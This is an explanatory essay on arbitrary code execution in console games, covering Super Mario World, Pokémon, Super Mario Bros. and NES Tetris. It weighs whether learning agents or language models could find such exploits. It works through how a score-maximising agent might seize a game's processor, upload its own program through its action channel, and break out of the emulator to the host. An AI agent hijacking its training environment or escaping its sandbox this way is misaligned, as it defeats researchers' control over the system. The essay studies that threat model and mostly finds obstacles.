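A person can do every step in *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE*. The player finds exact pixels by lining Mario up with the scenery and can pause to check. Most of the timing is lenient by speedrunning standards, and the clamps hold down the buttons on the extra controllers. But a person can't change the buttons on several controllers every frame, as Masterjun does at the end of his 42-second run from 2014.

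In the other games the gap between software and hands was small:

- At least three people had done the *Super Mario Bros. 3* exploit in real time by April 2014. The fastest needed 3 minutes 31 seconds, against 2:54.98 for the tool-assisted run.
- In *Ocarina of Time*, the first tool-assisted run to use code execution followed a route designed for human players. They put their instructions in the name they type when starting a new game. The later run described above replaces this with inputs that change on six consecutive frames.
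- The *Lost Levels* exploit was tool-assisted at first, but within weeks Niftski had done it by hand, initially in level 8-4 alone and then in a full run.

Players probably couldn't perform the tool-assisted method for *The Lost Levels* unchanged by hand. On a NES controller, the byte 6C means pressing B, select, up and down together, and 8D also includes both up and down. The cross-shaped pad normally prevents pressing up and down at once, but an emulator allows it. Players who do the exploit by hand also hold B and select on a second controller. The Gold Split says this stops the game from clearing the slots, while alexyweb and colleagues say it prevents a crash. The crash explanation is more convincing because B and select together make the byte 60, the instruction to return.

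### The Atari 2600

No published case shows a player running code through the joystick in an Atari 2600 game. jimrandomh (2016), in *Looking for arbitrary code execution through an Atari game*, asked the programmers on the AtariAge forum about this. They replied that the processor will run instructions from working memory and that jumps to computed addresses are common, but that they knew of no suitable bug in any commercial game. Kotaku reports a *Barnstorming* record set with a glitch, and a run on TASVideos uses glitches to pass through walls and finish *Adventure* in under 30 seconds, but neither involves running code through the joystick.

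One of the programmers argued that bugs are rare on the Atari because the games are too small to have room for them. This argument is weak evidence that bugs are rare, since researchers found the blinking level in *Q\*bert* two years later, and the error in *The Lost Levels* went unnoticed for almost 39 years even though speedrunners had studied the game closely.

Play could plausibly corrupt a value in an Atari game's memory, and a route from there to the program counter might be easier to find than on later consoles. The programmer Nukey Shay says that Atari games usually jump to a computed address by putting it on the stack and executing a return instruction. The stack shares 128 bytes of memory with the score and the positions of objects, so a stray write could easily hit the stack.

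The main obstacle on the Atari is getting enough bytes that the player can control. Four SNES controllers supply eight bytes that the player can set almost freely. An Atari joystick allows only 18 combinations of direction and button, which the processor reads from separate places, and these can't form a useful series of instructions. The player would have to build the instructions from positions, counters and scores, many of which the game rewrites on every frame. Instructions average about two bytes each, so even the Atari's entire working memory would hold only about 64, leaving no space for the game's own values.

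The cartridge also limits an exploit because its code cannot change and an ordinary Atari cartridge has no memory for saved games, so anything the player writes is lost when the console is switched off. An exploit can still jump to code already on the cartridge. In *The Lost Levels*, one jump into an existing routine was enough to win, and in an Atari game, a jump to the routine that adds points could be just as useful to a score-maximising agent.

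Such an exploit would still leave the agent inside the emulated console. jimrandomh hoped to then reach the host computer through a bug in the emulator, Stella, but the forum's programmers thought this very unlikely, because Atari code can pass Stella only simple instructions and register values.

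## Writing and running a program through the controller

The exploit in *The Lost Levels* needs only a few bytes, because the routine that starts the ending is already on the cartridge. A player who wants the console to do something new, such as run a different game, has to write the program into memory first. Placing shells and fireballs is too slow for more than a handful of bytes. Speedrunners therefore use that handful for a *loader*, a short program that brings in a longer one. A typical loader works like this:

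1. Read which buttons the player is holding.
2. Store the pattern as a number at a chosen address.
3. Move on to the next address and repeat.
4. Once enough bytes have arrived, jump to the first of them.

Each button represents one binary digit, so eight buttons make one byte. Once the loader is running, the buttons supply numbers instead of moving a character.

Some loaders are simple enough to operate by hand. *Full Control* (Cryo, 2016) describes one for the Pokémon games in which each button adds its own value to the current byte. Pressing the same button twice in a row moves on to the next byte, and holding start and select together runs whatever the player has written.

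### A program made of items

Robert McIntyre wrote whole programs into the Game Boy game *Pokémon Yellow*. Hackaday's *Programming a Game Boy while playing Pokemon* (2012) reports that he was inspired by a speedrun in which the player p4wn3r finishes the game in 1 minute 36 seconds. The player restarts the game while it is saving, which corrupts the list of captured Pokémon, and then swaps two entries, which corrupts the item list as well. The item list normally ends after 20 places, but the corrupted list continues into other parts of memory, where the player can rearrange bytes as if they were items. p4wn3r used this to make the front door of the hero's house lead to the end of the game.

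In *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack*, McIntyre explains how he made the door lead to a department store instead and bought items there to write a program. The game stores each item as two bytes, one for the kind of item and one for the quantity. Lemonade is item 62, so sixteen lemonades are stored as the bytes 62 and 16, which the Game Boy's processor reads as "put 16 in register A". McIntyre could therefore write instructions by buying the right items in the right quantities and depositing them in order in the game's storage computer.

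Few items have useful numbers, and the player can normally hold no more than 99 of each. McIntyre got round both limits with a glitch item whose number is 0. The processor takes a 0 to mean "do nothing", and he had 255 of these items, so he could deposit any quantity he needed. One part of his program works like this:

- He deposits 230 glitch items, which gives the bytes 0 and 230. The 0 does nothing, and 230 begins an instruction that keeps some bits of a number and clears the rest.
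- He then deposits 55 Parlyz Heals. This is item 15, and the 15 completes the instruction as "keep the bottom four bits".
- The quantity, 55, is an instruction that has no effect that matters here.

Selling the glitch items to the store for 414,925 each also paid for the shopping. The finished program took about 92 numbers, and McIntyre says half of them had no overall effect.

Even so, the program he could make from items was very limited, so he used three loaders, each of which brought in the next:

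1. The loader made of items reads only the A, B, start and select buttons, which gives 4 bits per frame. It stores about 200 bytes and jumps to them. At 60 frames per second this takes just under 7 seconds.
2. The next loader reads all eight buttons, so it gets a whole byte per frame. It can write any number of bytes anywhere in memory and jump to any address.
3. The last one does the same and also displays the bytes on the screen as they arrive.

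He started the loader made of items by using letters from his rival's name to overwrite an address that the game regularly jumps to. The payload was a picture, a song, and the programs to display and play them. TASVideos' *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack* gives the run's length as 12 minutes 51.87 seconds. Software worked out and entered all the button presses.

McIntyre contrasts the game with chess, where no sequence of moves can change the rules into those of another game. This is true on a physical board, but a chess program stores its position in memory, and only its code determines whether a move can corrupt that memory. Tic-tac-toe also has fixed rules, yet the tic-tac-toe programs crashed when an opponent played a distant square.

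### Snake and Pong inside Super Mario World

In January 2014, a replay device played one of Masterjun's runs on a real Super Nintendo at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity event where people show speedruns to a live audience. The device plugs into the controller ports and sends recorded button presses. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter say in *Pokémon Plays Twitch* that the run programmed the games *Snake* and *Pong* into *Super Mario World*.

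Masterjun (2014), in *Masterjun's SNES Super Mario World "arbitrary code execution, playaround" in 02:25.19*, says that roughly the first 100 seconds are the same as in his earlier glitched run, in which a P-switch sends the processor to the controller data. The rest is new. The device could imitate eight controllers, each of which supplied 16 bits, and the console read all eight three times per frame. This comes to

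$$8 \times 2 \times 3 = 48 \text{ bytes per frame}$$

or nearly 2,900 bytes per second. Masterjun adds that three readings per frame was a restriction he accepted for the device's sake, and that he could otherwise use 30.

The run never reaches the game's ending. The TASVideos judge who accepted it wrote that only a version with a better payload could replace it, not a faster one. Players have since tried to make better payloads in other games. Kotaku Australia describes a *Pokémon Yellow* run by MrWint that plays footage from any Game Boy game in real time, within the limits of the hardware, such as its four sound channels. Another run on TASVideos shows the music video *Bad Apple!!* in a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, with the pictures and sound sent as packets of controller input.

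### SethBling's 331 bytes

All these runs needed a machine to press the buttons. On 27 March 2016, SethBling became the first person to enter a new game by hand, writing a simple version of the mobile game *Flappy Bird* into *Super Mario World* during a live broadcast. Kotaku Australia reports that the console and cartridge were unmodified, though he needed a multitap to connect several controllers.

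The 331 bytes were machine code, although Fortune (2016) quotes him as calling them "the source code for Flappy Bird". A Super Nintendo hacker called p4plus2 had written them beforehand, according to Engadget (2016). Kill Screen reports that the preparation took months. The program saved space by using graphics from *Super Mario World*.

Hackaday summarises SethBling's notes on the procedure:

1. He raised Mario's power-up state with the glitch that the credits exploit also uses.
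2. He stopped the level timer.
3. He wrote his first bytes by standing Mario on an exact pixel and collecting a mushroom. Mario's horizontal position supplied the value of each byte, and SethBling had to judge it by eye from the background.
4. He used these bytes for a small routine that displays Mario's position in the coin counter. From then on he could read the value off the screen.
5. He wrote a loader that stores Mario's position whenever Mario does a spin jump.
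6. He entered *Flappy Bird* one spin jump at a time.

The loader also calculated a *checksum*, a number that depends on all the bytes and comes out wrong if one of them is wrong. If SethBling made a mistake while entering *Flappy Bird*, he could restart that step without repeating the earlier ones. A mistake in those earlier steps could crash the game.

Each of the 331 positions stood for a value, and the spin jump wrote that value, as The Next Web (2016) reports. Kill Screen incorrectly writes that the positions corresponded to memory locations.

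#### How long it took

Press reports disagree about how long the injection took. The Next Web says it took less than an hour, including about 20 minutes of preparation, and Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* also puts it under an hour. Burden's *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* gives an hour and a half, but also quotes SethBling as saying that "it took about an hour to complete the whole code injection." SethBling's own figure is the best one, and the longer one may include parts of the broadcast before or after the injection.

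If the preparation did take 20 minutes, about 40 remained for the 331 bytes, or one byte every 7 seconds.

#### A loader in seven bytes

SethBling and Mally, in *Installing SMW Hex Editor on Canoe*, give complete instructions for a similar project that needs only one controller. Its first general-purpose loader is just seven bytes long. The player writes it by having Yoshi spit out seven shells at chosen pixels:

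| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A5 94 | Put Mario's horizontal position in register A |
| A4 EB | Put Yoshi's horizontal position in register Y |
| 97 F0 | Store A at a base address plus Y |
| 60 | Return to the game |

The player places Yoshi on the pixel that represents the address and Mario on the pixel that represents the value, then collects a mushroom or fire flower. This makes the game run the seven bytes, which write one byte to memory. Only the lowest byte of a position counts, so the same value repeats every 256 pixels and the player never has to walk far.

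This loader doesn't read the controller at all. It reads the positions of two characters, which the player controls by ordinary movement.

The player's early writes make the rest of the work easier by giving unlimited time and displaying Mario's position in the coin counter. Another addition moves Yoshi one pixel to the left whenever the player presses A. The same button makes Mario spin jump, so each spin jump now stores a byte and selects the address for the next one. With these aids, the player enters a hex editor, a 149-byte program that displays the console's memory as a grid of numbers. The player can change any of these numbers with the direction pad and shoulder buttons, and can therefore enter further programs without moving Mario.

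### How much a controller can send

An agent's short list of actions might seem too narrow a channel for a program. Suppose the agent can choose among $N$ inputs and makes $f$ choices per second. If a loader can tell all the inputs apart, the agent can send at most

$$R = f \log_2 N$$

bits per second, and a program of $B$ bytes takes at least

$$t = \frac{8B}{R}$$

seconds. SethBling's 331 bytes are 2,648 bits. A Super Nintendo reads 16 bits per controller 60.1 times a second, so a replay device needs 166 frames to send them, or 2.8 seconds.

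An ordinary controller is slightly slower, because it has only 12 buttons and uses the other four bits to identify itself. Its direction pad allows only nine of the 16 combinations of its four directions. With the eight remaining buttons, this gives $9 \times 2^8 = 2{,}304$ possible inputs, or about 11 bits per frame.

| Sender | Choices per step | Steps per second | Bits per second | Time for 331 bytes |
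|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay device, one controller | 65,536 | 60.1 | 962 | 2.8 seconds |
| Ordinary controller, new input every frame | 2,304 | 60.1 | 671 | 3.9 seconds |
| Agent with all 18 Atari actions | 18 | 15 | 63 | 42 seconds |
| Agent with the four *Breakout* actions | 4 | 15 | 30 | 88 seconds |
| Agent with two actions | 2 | 15 | 15 | 3 minutes |
| SethBling, including preparation | – | – | 0.7 | About an hour |

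So an agent with 18 actions could send the program more than 80 times as fast as SethBling did. A simple loader could ignore two of the actions and take 4 bits from each of the other 16, as McIntyre's first loader did with four buttons. The agent would then need 662 actions, or 44 seconds, to send the program.

Time limits on an episode don't do much to stop an agent from entering a program. In the Freiburg experiments with *Q\*bert*, a game could last 25,000 steps. With all 18 actions, that is enough to send about 13 kilobytes, more than three times the contents of a 4-kilobyte cartridge. Sticky actions would corrupt some of the bytes, but a loader that shows what it has stored would let the agent find and re-enter them, though this would take longer.

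The input channel is therefore wide enough for an agent to send its own code, but the calculation assumes that a loader is already running. Getting the loader running is the difficult part, because the agent must first find a bug that redirects the processor and then place the loader's bytes by playing the game. McIntyre needed to place 92 bytes, while SethBling and Mally needed only seven.

The Atari's 128 bytes of memory could hold a seven-byte loader but not the 331-byte *Flappy Bird* program. An agent with 18 actions would need about 16 seconds to send a program that filled the memory.

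### From a Game Boy to a live chat

A payload can do whatever the console can do, including sending commands to any machine connected to it. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter, known online as dwangoAC, Ilari and p4plus2, used this ability at Awesome Games Done Quick in January 2015. They started in *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game, and ended with a program on a Super Nintendo that displayed live messages from the streaming site Twitch.

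They ran the game in a Super Game Boy, an adapter that contains a Game Boy and plugs into the Super Nintendo. A replay device pressed the buttons. The attack had seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The player names the rival and resets the console during a save, and the game then counts 255 Pokémon | 3–7 bytes per minute |
| 1 | Swapping Pokémon and throwing away items builds a loader on the Game Boy | 30 bytes per second once it runs |
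| 2 | The loader brings in a 39-byte program that takes over the Super Nintendo | – |
| 3 | The Super Nintendo runs instructions directly from the controllers and stores a new loader | 60 bytes per second |
| 4 | That loader stores 8 bytes per frame | 480 bytes per second |
| 5 | A better loader reads the controllers eight times per frame | 3,840 bytes per second |
| 6 | The chat program runs | Up to 3,840 bytes per second |

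Cecil and colleagues give 3,840 bytes per second for stage 4 as well, but 8 bytes per frame is 480 bytes per second. Stage 5 is more than 30,000 times as fast as stage 0, so nobody enters a whole program by the method that starts the exploit.

#### The loader on the Game Boy

Much of the Game Boy loader was built from the rival's name, which the game stores as one byte per letter. Throwing away an item lowers its quantity by 1. One byte in the name was F1, and throwing away one "item" changed it to F0, the first byte of the instruction that reads the buttons. This works only on bytes that the game treats as quantities. Swapping two Pokémon shifts the data by an odd number of bytes, so the bytes that were item numbers become quantities, and the team could lower those too.

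The finished loader is 13 bytes long. The Super Game Boy never passes on left and right together, or up and down together, so a single reading of the buttons can't produce every byte. The loader therefore reads the buttons on two successive frames and subtracts the earlier number from the later one. The byte 48, for example, would require left and right together. Instead, the device can hold right (16) on one frame and up (64) on the next, and the loader calculates 64 − 16 = 48.

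Each time the loader stores a new byte, the processor runs the area that holds the bytes, even though the program there is still incomplete. The team therefore began by writing an instruction that jumps over the next 39 bytes. They then filled in those bytes and changed a later instruction to jump back to the start of them.

#### Crossing to the Super Nintendo

Getting from the Game Boy to the Super Nintendo required no further bug. Nintendo had given the Super Game Boy a set of commands that a Game Boy program can send to the Super Nintendo. One writes data to any address in the Super Nintendo's memory, and another makes its processor jump to any address. Cecil and colleagues stress that both are documented and not leftovers from testing. Nintendo presumably expected only its licensed games to send them.

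The 39-byte program sent one command of each kind. The jump led to 0x4218, the address of the controller data that the *Super Mario World* exploits also use. On every frame, the device then held buttons that formed these eight bytes:

- Two bytes to put a chosen number in register A.
- Three bytes to store that number at a chosen address.
- Three bytes to wait for the next frame and go back to the beginning.

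For a while, the Super Nintendo's entire program consisted of whichever buttons were held at the time. This program wrote one byte of the next loader each frame.

The team tested all this on an emulator that Liusvaara had assembled from two existing ones. It differed slightly from the real machines, so input timed for the emulator was off by eight frames on the console. They found the right offset by trial and error, and each attempt took about five minutes.

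#### What the team had connected

The chain of exploits ended at the Super Nintendo. The performers had set up everything beyond it:

- The replay device sat in the controller ports. It could also set the four bits that a controller uses to identify itself, and it used a data line that normally carries nothing without a multitap.
- A wire ran from the device to a pin on the underside of the console, so that the device could reset it at the right moment.
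- A laptop fed the device over USB. Its scripts took messages from the Twitch chat and turned them into button presses.
- Speech software on the team's side gave a voice to TASBot, the toy robot that held the device.
- The Super Nintendo showed a picture of the TASVideos website changing colour. The team changed the real website at the same time from outside.
- Viewers appeared to steer a camera by typing directions. A volunteer was moving it.

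The chat therefore reached the console through the same ports as any other input, after the laptop had translated it. The console had no network connection of its own, and Cecil and colleagues describe no way for it to send anything back. Over 100,000 people watched the first performance, in which a faulty script on the laptop kept the game's hero from speaking his lines, but the second performance worked a week later.

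The *Ocarina of Time* showing at Summer Games Done Quick in 2022 worked similarly. A player set up the exploit by hand, and TASBot then sent the new content through the controller ports. The performers had connected TASBot and prepared the data it sent.

Both *Pokémon* exploits also require restarting the game in the middle of a save. Cecil and colleagues say a person can do this within the window of about 20 milliseconds. But the reset switch is not on the controller, and a training interface normally doesn't let the agent trigger resets, so an agent with a fixed list of buttons might not have been able to start either exploit. The *Super Mario World* exploits don't require a reset.

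### From the emulator to the host computer

The next machine an agent could affect after the emulated console is usually the computer running the emulator. If the emulator handles every address and value correctly, a payload can change anything in the emulated console but nothing outside it.

SethBling and Mally wrote their hex editor instructions for Canoe, Nintendo's own Super Nintendo emulator, which runs on the Switch and several other consoles. The editor gives the player complete control of the emulated console's memory, but it can't reach any address outside the emulated Super Nintendo, and the procedure doesn't affect the Switch's own software.

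Some emulator bugs have let game data affect the host computer. Programs that play music files from old consoles have had the same problem. These files can contain code for the console's processor, so the program has to emulate that processor to produce the sound. In 2016, the security researcher Chris Evans showed that flaws in such programs could let a music file run code on the computer playing it.

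An attacker who supplies a music file can choose all its contents in advance, whereas an agent plays a cartridge that researchers chose. The agent would therefore have to take over the game before it could run any code that might trigger a flaw in the emulator. If the emulator ran in a restricted part of the host, the agent would need another flaw to escape the restrictions.

A player therefore needs a separate flaw to get through each layer, unless somebody has already provided a way through, as Nintendo did with the Super Game Boy's commands. A bug in *Super Mario World* helps a player exploit a bug in an emulator only by letting them send the emulator unusual instructions. People who understood the console in detail spent months preparing the *Flappy Bird* payload, and it ran only on the console.

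## How exploits are found: reward, search and knowledge of the code

People worked out every reported exploit that runs code through a game's controls. Learning agents have found other glitches, mostly ones that raise a score. This difference more likely comes from how people and agents search than from their inputs, since a speedrun and an agent's game are both lists of button presses. An agent learns from changes in its reward, so if a glitch raises the reward immediately, the agent can start learning it the first time it stumbles on it. Code execution usually takes many steps, and the agent gets no reward for them until the last one works.

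### Ten inputs in a row

Suppose a glitch needs an exact sequence of 10 inputs, and an agent picks each input at random from the Atari's 18. The chance that a given try succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{18^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{3.57 \times 10^{12}}$$

or one in about 3.6 trillion. Each try lasts 40 frames if the training interface repeats every action for four frames. An emulator that produces 6,000 frames per second gets through 150 tries per second, so it would need about 750 years on average to hit the right sequence.

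If the agent got a reward for every correct input and kept what it had learned, it could find the inputs one at a time. Each would take 18 tries on average, so all ten would take $10 \times 18 = 180$ tries, or about a second of emulation. An agent that never repeated a wrong guess would need only 95 tries on average.

Most glitches require less exact inputs than this. If a step only requires pushing the joystick to the left, six of the 18 inputs work, because adding up, down or the fire button doesn't change the result. Ten such steps in a row succeed by chance once in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ tries, and the same emulator can run that many in under seven minutes. Random play can therefore find even a fairly long glitch if each step accepts several different inputs.

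Salimans and Chen use a toy problem, the *blind cliff walk*, to show how the amount of exploration needed grows with the distance between rewards. An agent starts at one end of a row of $N$ states. In each state, one action moves it to the next state and the other sends it off the cliff and back to the start. It gets a reward only at the far end, and nothing it learns in one state helps in another. If it chooses actions at random, it takes on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the first reward.

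A recording of a successful walk greatly reduces the number of training steps, because training can start near the end and work backwards, as it did for Salimans and Chen's *Montezuma's Revenge* agent. Each of the $N$ states then takes roughly $N$ steps to learn, so the whole row takes about $N^2$. With 40 states, that is about 1,600 steps instead of a trillion. Salimans and Chen ran both versions, and the number of steps grew as they had predicted.

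The first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is a similar problem. To reach it, the character has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of making each of these five moves, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Starting near the end works only if someone has a recording that already ends in the reward. A researcher could probably use this method to teach an agent a known exploit, such as the credits glitch in *Super Mario World*, but it can't help with an exploit that nobody has found.

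Code execution is also harder than the cliff walk because an agent in a game has other sources of reward, which an agent on the cliff lacks. The tricks with Yoshi that raise Mario's power-up state in *Super Mario World*, for example, bring him no closer to the end of the level, and a mistake will probably crash the game. An agent rewarded for score or progress does better by continuing to play the level. The bugs that agents found in *Q\*bert* and *Montezuma's Revenge* occur at the end of a level, where ordinary rewards lead an agent anyway, and they start to yield reward within moments.

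### Evolution and stored states

Purely random inputs rarely produce sustained behaviour. The evolution strategy that found the *Q\*bert* bug improves on this by changing a network's weights instead of its individual actions. Each changed copy behaves consistently for a whole game, so if it tends to move at an odd moment, it will do so whenever that moment recurs. This probably helps with glitches that need repeated behaviour. But evolution still selects by final score, so a copy that put a strange value into memory without gaining points would drop out of the next round.

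Go-Explore keeps places instead of policies. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it because methods that reward an agent for novelty tend to fail in two ways. An agent may leave a promising area half explored and never return, because the novelty on the way there has worn off. If it does try to return, the random actions that are supposed to help it explore keep knocking it off course. Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. It maintains an archive of *cells*, each of which stands for a group of similar game states, and repeats four steps:

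1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those that seem promising, for example because the search has seldom visited them.
2. Load the emulator's save state for that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with a save state, the route and the score. If the search has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

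In the simplest version, a cell is the screen image shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels, with the brightness of each rounded to a whole number from 0 to 8. The search uses no neural network. The runs that solved the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* did so after 640 million frames on average, or about 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. Loading save states instead of replaying each route cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. Ecoffet and colleagues note that a standard planning method, which also had access to the emulator, scored nothing in this game.

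In the example with 10 inputs, Go-Explore would not need a reward for each correct input. Each one would only have to change the picture enough to make a new cell, which the search could store and continue from. The number of tries needed would fall from trillions towards hundreds.

Memory corruption often doesn't change the image on screen, though. In *Super Mario World*, a Yoshi with an empty mouth probably looks the same as a Yoshi holding a null sprite, the non-existent object that the exploit depends on. Go-Explore would treat the two as one cell and, if the scores were equal, keep the shorter route, which is the one without the glitch.

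A search can define its cells by memory instead. *TopoExplore* (2026), which compares a newer method with Go-Explore, reads the level, room, keys and approximate position in *Montezuma's Revenge* directly from the Atari's RAM. These values describe ordinary progress, so a corrupted byte elsewhere still wouldn't create a new cell. If the cells used all 128 bytes, nearly every frame would become a new cell, because timers change constantly. Someone therefore has to choose which bytes to include, and that requires knowing how the program uses them.

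### What people read in the code

People who look for code execution rely heavily on information that is not on the screen. Besides save states, they use a *memory viewer*, which shows the values at chosen addresses while the game runs, and a *trace log*, which lists every instruction the processor executes. For well-studied games they also have a *disassembly*, the machine code turned back into readable instructions, with labels that explain what the parts do.

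The players who achieved code execution in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* describe on TASVideos how they found it. threecreepio started looking in early 2025, after the exploit in *The Lost Levels*, and expected to confirm that it was impossible. It took about a year:

1. threecreepio built a modified copy of the game to look through its level data. It showed a large number of usable enemies in the "minus world", a glitched level in which the disk version reads part of its own program as a list of enemies.
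2. He needed to fill every enemy slot at the right moment, but the enemies never lined up. He eventually realised that one of them becomes a beetle once the player has finished the game, and that this beetle turns to face the player when it lands. Mario could therefore lead it into position.
3. With the slots full, the game's faulty search for a free one wrote 0x84 over the byte that records what Mario is doing, such as jumping or climbing. Its normal values are 0 to 3. The jump table then sent the processor to 0x2060, an address that belongs to the picture chip.
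4. The value that the processor reads there depends on what the chip is doing at that instant. OnehundredthCoin had just studied this part of the chip for an emulator he was writing. He worked out that the height of a squid on the screen could supply the value, and that the processor would read the same byte three times in a row.
5. He copied the console's memory from just before the jump into his own emulator and ran all 256 possible values. About 20 of them wrote to somewhere useful, and threecreepio looked up each one in the disassembly.
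6. Simplistic6502 noticed that playing as Luigi puts a 1 instead of a 0 in one of the processor's registers, which shifts some of these writes by one byte. One of them now changed an instruction in the code for mushrooms and other power-ups.

After that change, the processor jumps into working memory when a mushroom finishes rising out of its block, landing a few bytes before the controller data. threecreepio had full control within 15 minutes of trying it.

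OnehundredthCoin's brute-force search took only 256 trials because his knowledge of the picture chip had already reduced the problem to a single byte. The finished payload takes 12 frames of input on two controllers, which together supply 16 bits per frame, so there are $2^{192}$ possible sequences, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Many of them might work, but the players did not need to search them because they looked up which values the game checks before it starts the ending and wrote instructions to set them.

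Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) describes a code execution exploit in *Super Mario Bros.* and notes that players might be expected to have found every secret in the game's code after more than 40 years. An agent would have had little reason to find this exploit, because its first half ends in a crash, after which the player resets the console. The players write that the run's "primary goal is to achieve the impossible." The completed run is slower than the fastest tool-assisted run without code execution, so even a reward for speed would have favoured leaving the glitch alone.

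### The crash in NES Tetris

A program and human players reached the part of NES *Tetris* where the game can crash, and people who had read the code showed how to exploit the crash.

Greg Cannon wrote StackRabbit to play NES Tetris without human limits on reaction time and button speed. Nintendo Life (2022) dates his video of it to the summer of 2021. According to Boing Boing's *Watch an A.I. tear through 237 levels of NES Tetris* (2021), StackRabbit got through 237 levels and scored 102 million points before the game stopped. The game's programmers had assumed that nobody would get past level 29, where the speed doubles.

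However, Cannon had modified the game's scoring code. biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash* explains that the modification changed when the game crashes and misled players about the crash for a long time. In the unmodified game, a crash becomes possible at level 155. The tool-assisted run in m_riss's *Submission #7624* (2022), which reaches the crash in about 70 minutes, also used a patched game.

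MetaFilter's *You weren't supposed to get this far* (2023) reports the first time a human player crashed NES Tetris. On 21 December 2023, a 13-year-old known as Blue Scuti reached level 157 with a record score of over 6.8 million, and the game stopped. Another player, Fractal, later crashed it by clearing a single line at level 155, which biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* identifies as the earliest point at which the game can crash.

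The console interrupts the processor about 60 times a second to draw the next frame, and the game can crash if it hasn't finished its other work by then. The score takes up three bytes, and only single-line clears change the lowest one, so their points take the longest to add. At level 155, adding them can take so long that the drawing routine starts before the game is done.

negative-seven's *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained* describes what goes wrong next. The drawing routine and the code that handles jump tables both use the first two bytes of memory, for different purposes. If the interruption comes in the middle of a jump, the processor can end up at an address that the game never intended. (TechSpot blames an overflow error, but the other two explanations agree on the timing and give more detail.)

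When NES Tetris fails, the processor normally jumps to the start of working memory and soon crashes. TechSpot reports that a video by Displaced Gamers showed how players can instead send it to an area with suitable contents by holding certain buttons as the crash occurs. This uses a quirk in how the Japanese version reads its controllers. HITB's *Hackers discover how to reprogram NES Tetris from within the game* reported in 2024 that players were using the crash to add new behaviour to the game on unmodified consoles and cartridges. Players had worked out the basic method from the game's code by 2021, at least two years before anyone reached the crash by hand.

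StackRabbit and Blue Scuti both reached these levels by playing well, but playing well doesn't lead to exploiting the crash. A crash ends the game and any further scoring, so a program that maximised its score would learn to avoid the crash, if it learned anything about it. Only somebody who knew what the processor was doing had a reason to hold down particular buttons when the game crashed.

### Language models as speedrunners

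Language models can plan in words, write code and draw on what they absorbed in training about famous games. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, tested how well they can speedrun. The benchmark has nine games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Pokémon Blue/Red*, *Mario Kart 64* and some open-source games that resemble them, and three settings:

- *Online*: the agent sees the current screen and chooses the next input or a short series of inputs.
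- *Offline from scratch*: the agent writes a complete list of inputs, frame by frame, and software plays it back. The agent then finds out whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took, or how far it got, and edits the list. It usually has 200 turns.
- *Offline with a seed*: the agent does the same, but starts with a slow list that already reaches the goal.

The offline settings are much like making a TAS. In some tests the agent could also use a scorer to try up to 200 lists per turn before submitting one. The table shows how many frames four models needed to finish the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to Mario. The seed took 9,498 frames.

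| Model | From scratch | From the seed | From the seed, with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Without the scorer, the models mostly made small changes to the slow seed run, and three of the four did far better when given no seed. With the scorer, all four moved away from the seed run, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7 percent of the human record. The number of trials made more difference here than the choice of model.

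Longer games were much harder. The fastest model playing online, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames to get the first badge in *Pokémon*, compared with about 40,435 for the human record. No model beat a human record in any game.

Fujinuma and colleagues do not name any glitch that an agent found. In *Mario Kart 64*, the human record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, but every model drove the course without shortcuts. A half-finished attempt at a shortcut usually makes a run slower, so an agent that keeps only faster runs would tend to discard it.

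The agents also had little success with runs that were already good. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 200 turns on a 2003 run of *Super Mario Bros.* that lasted 18,834 frames, and saved three frames, a twentieth of a second. This was not a record, because people have made faster tool-assisted runs since 2003. Merging two other near-optimal runs saved 26 frames. The paper doesn't attribute either saving to a glitch.

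Glitches can greatly shorten a *Pokémon* run. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a *Pokémon* game in 406.5 hours over two attempts. The fastest human run they cite, from a category that forbids glitches, takes 1 hour 43 minutes, while p4wn3r's glitched run of *Pokémon Yellow* takes 1 minute 36 seconds. An agent rewarded for speed would therefore gain a lot from a working exploit, but it would get no reward for completing only part of one.

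Knowledge from training didn't obviously help either. Fujinuma and colleagues compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar open-source game that is less likely to appear in the models' training text. No model improved its *Pokémon* seed by more than 1 percent, but two improved the *Tuxemon* seed by 6 to 7 percent. This is only weak evidence about the value of such knowledge, because the two seeds may have left different amounts of room for improvement and four of the ten models never produced a *Tuxemon* run that reached the goal.

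A web search in October 2026 found no agent that had reached code execution by playing a game. The search was brief and didn't cover the many projects in which language models play *Pokémon*, so it may have missed a case.

Models may do better when they can work on a program's code. Outside games, *RCE in Ladybird* (Dang and Duong, 2026) reports a code-execution bug in a web browser, as part of a series that pairs language models with human experts. In one SpeedrunBench test, agents playing the maze game *Astray* could open the game and its documentation and simulate the maze themselves, which is closer to how speedrunners work, but the results cover only how fast the agents finished.

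### Whether better search finds more exploits

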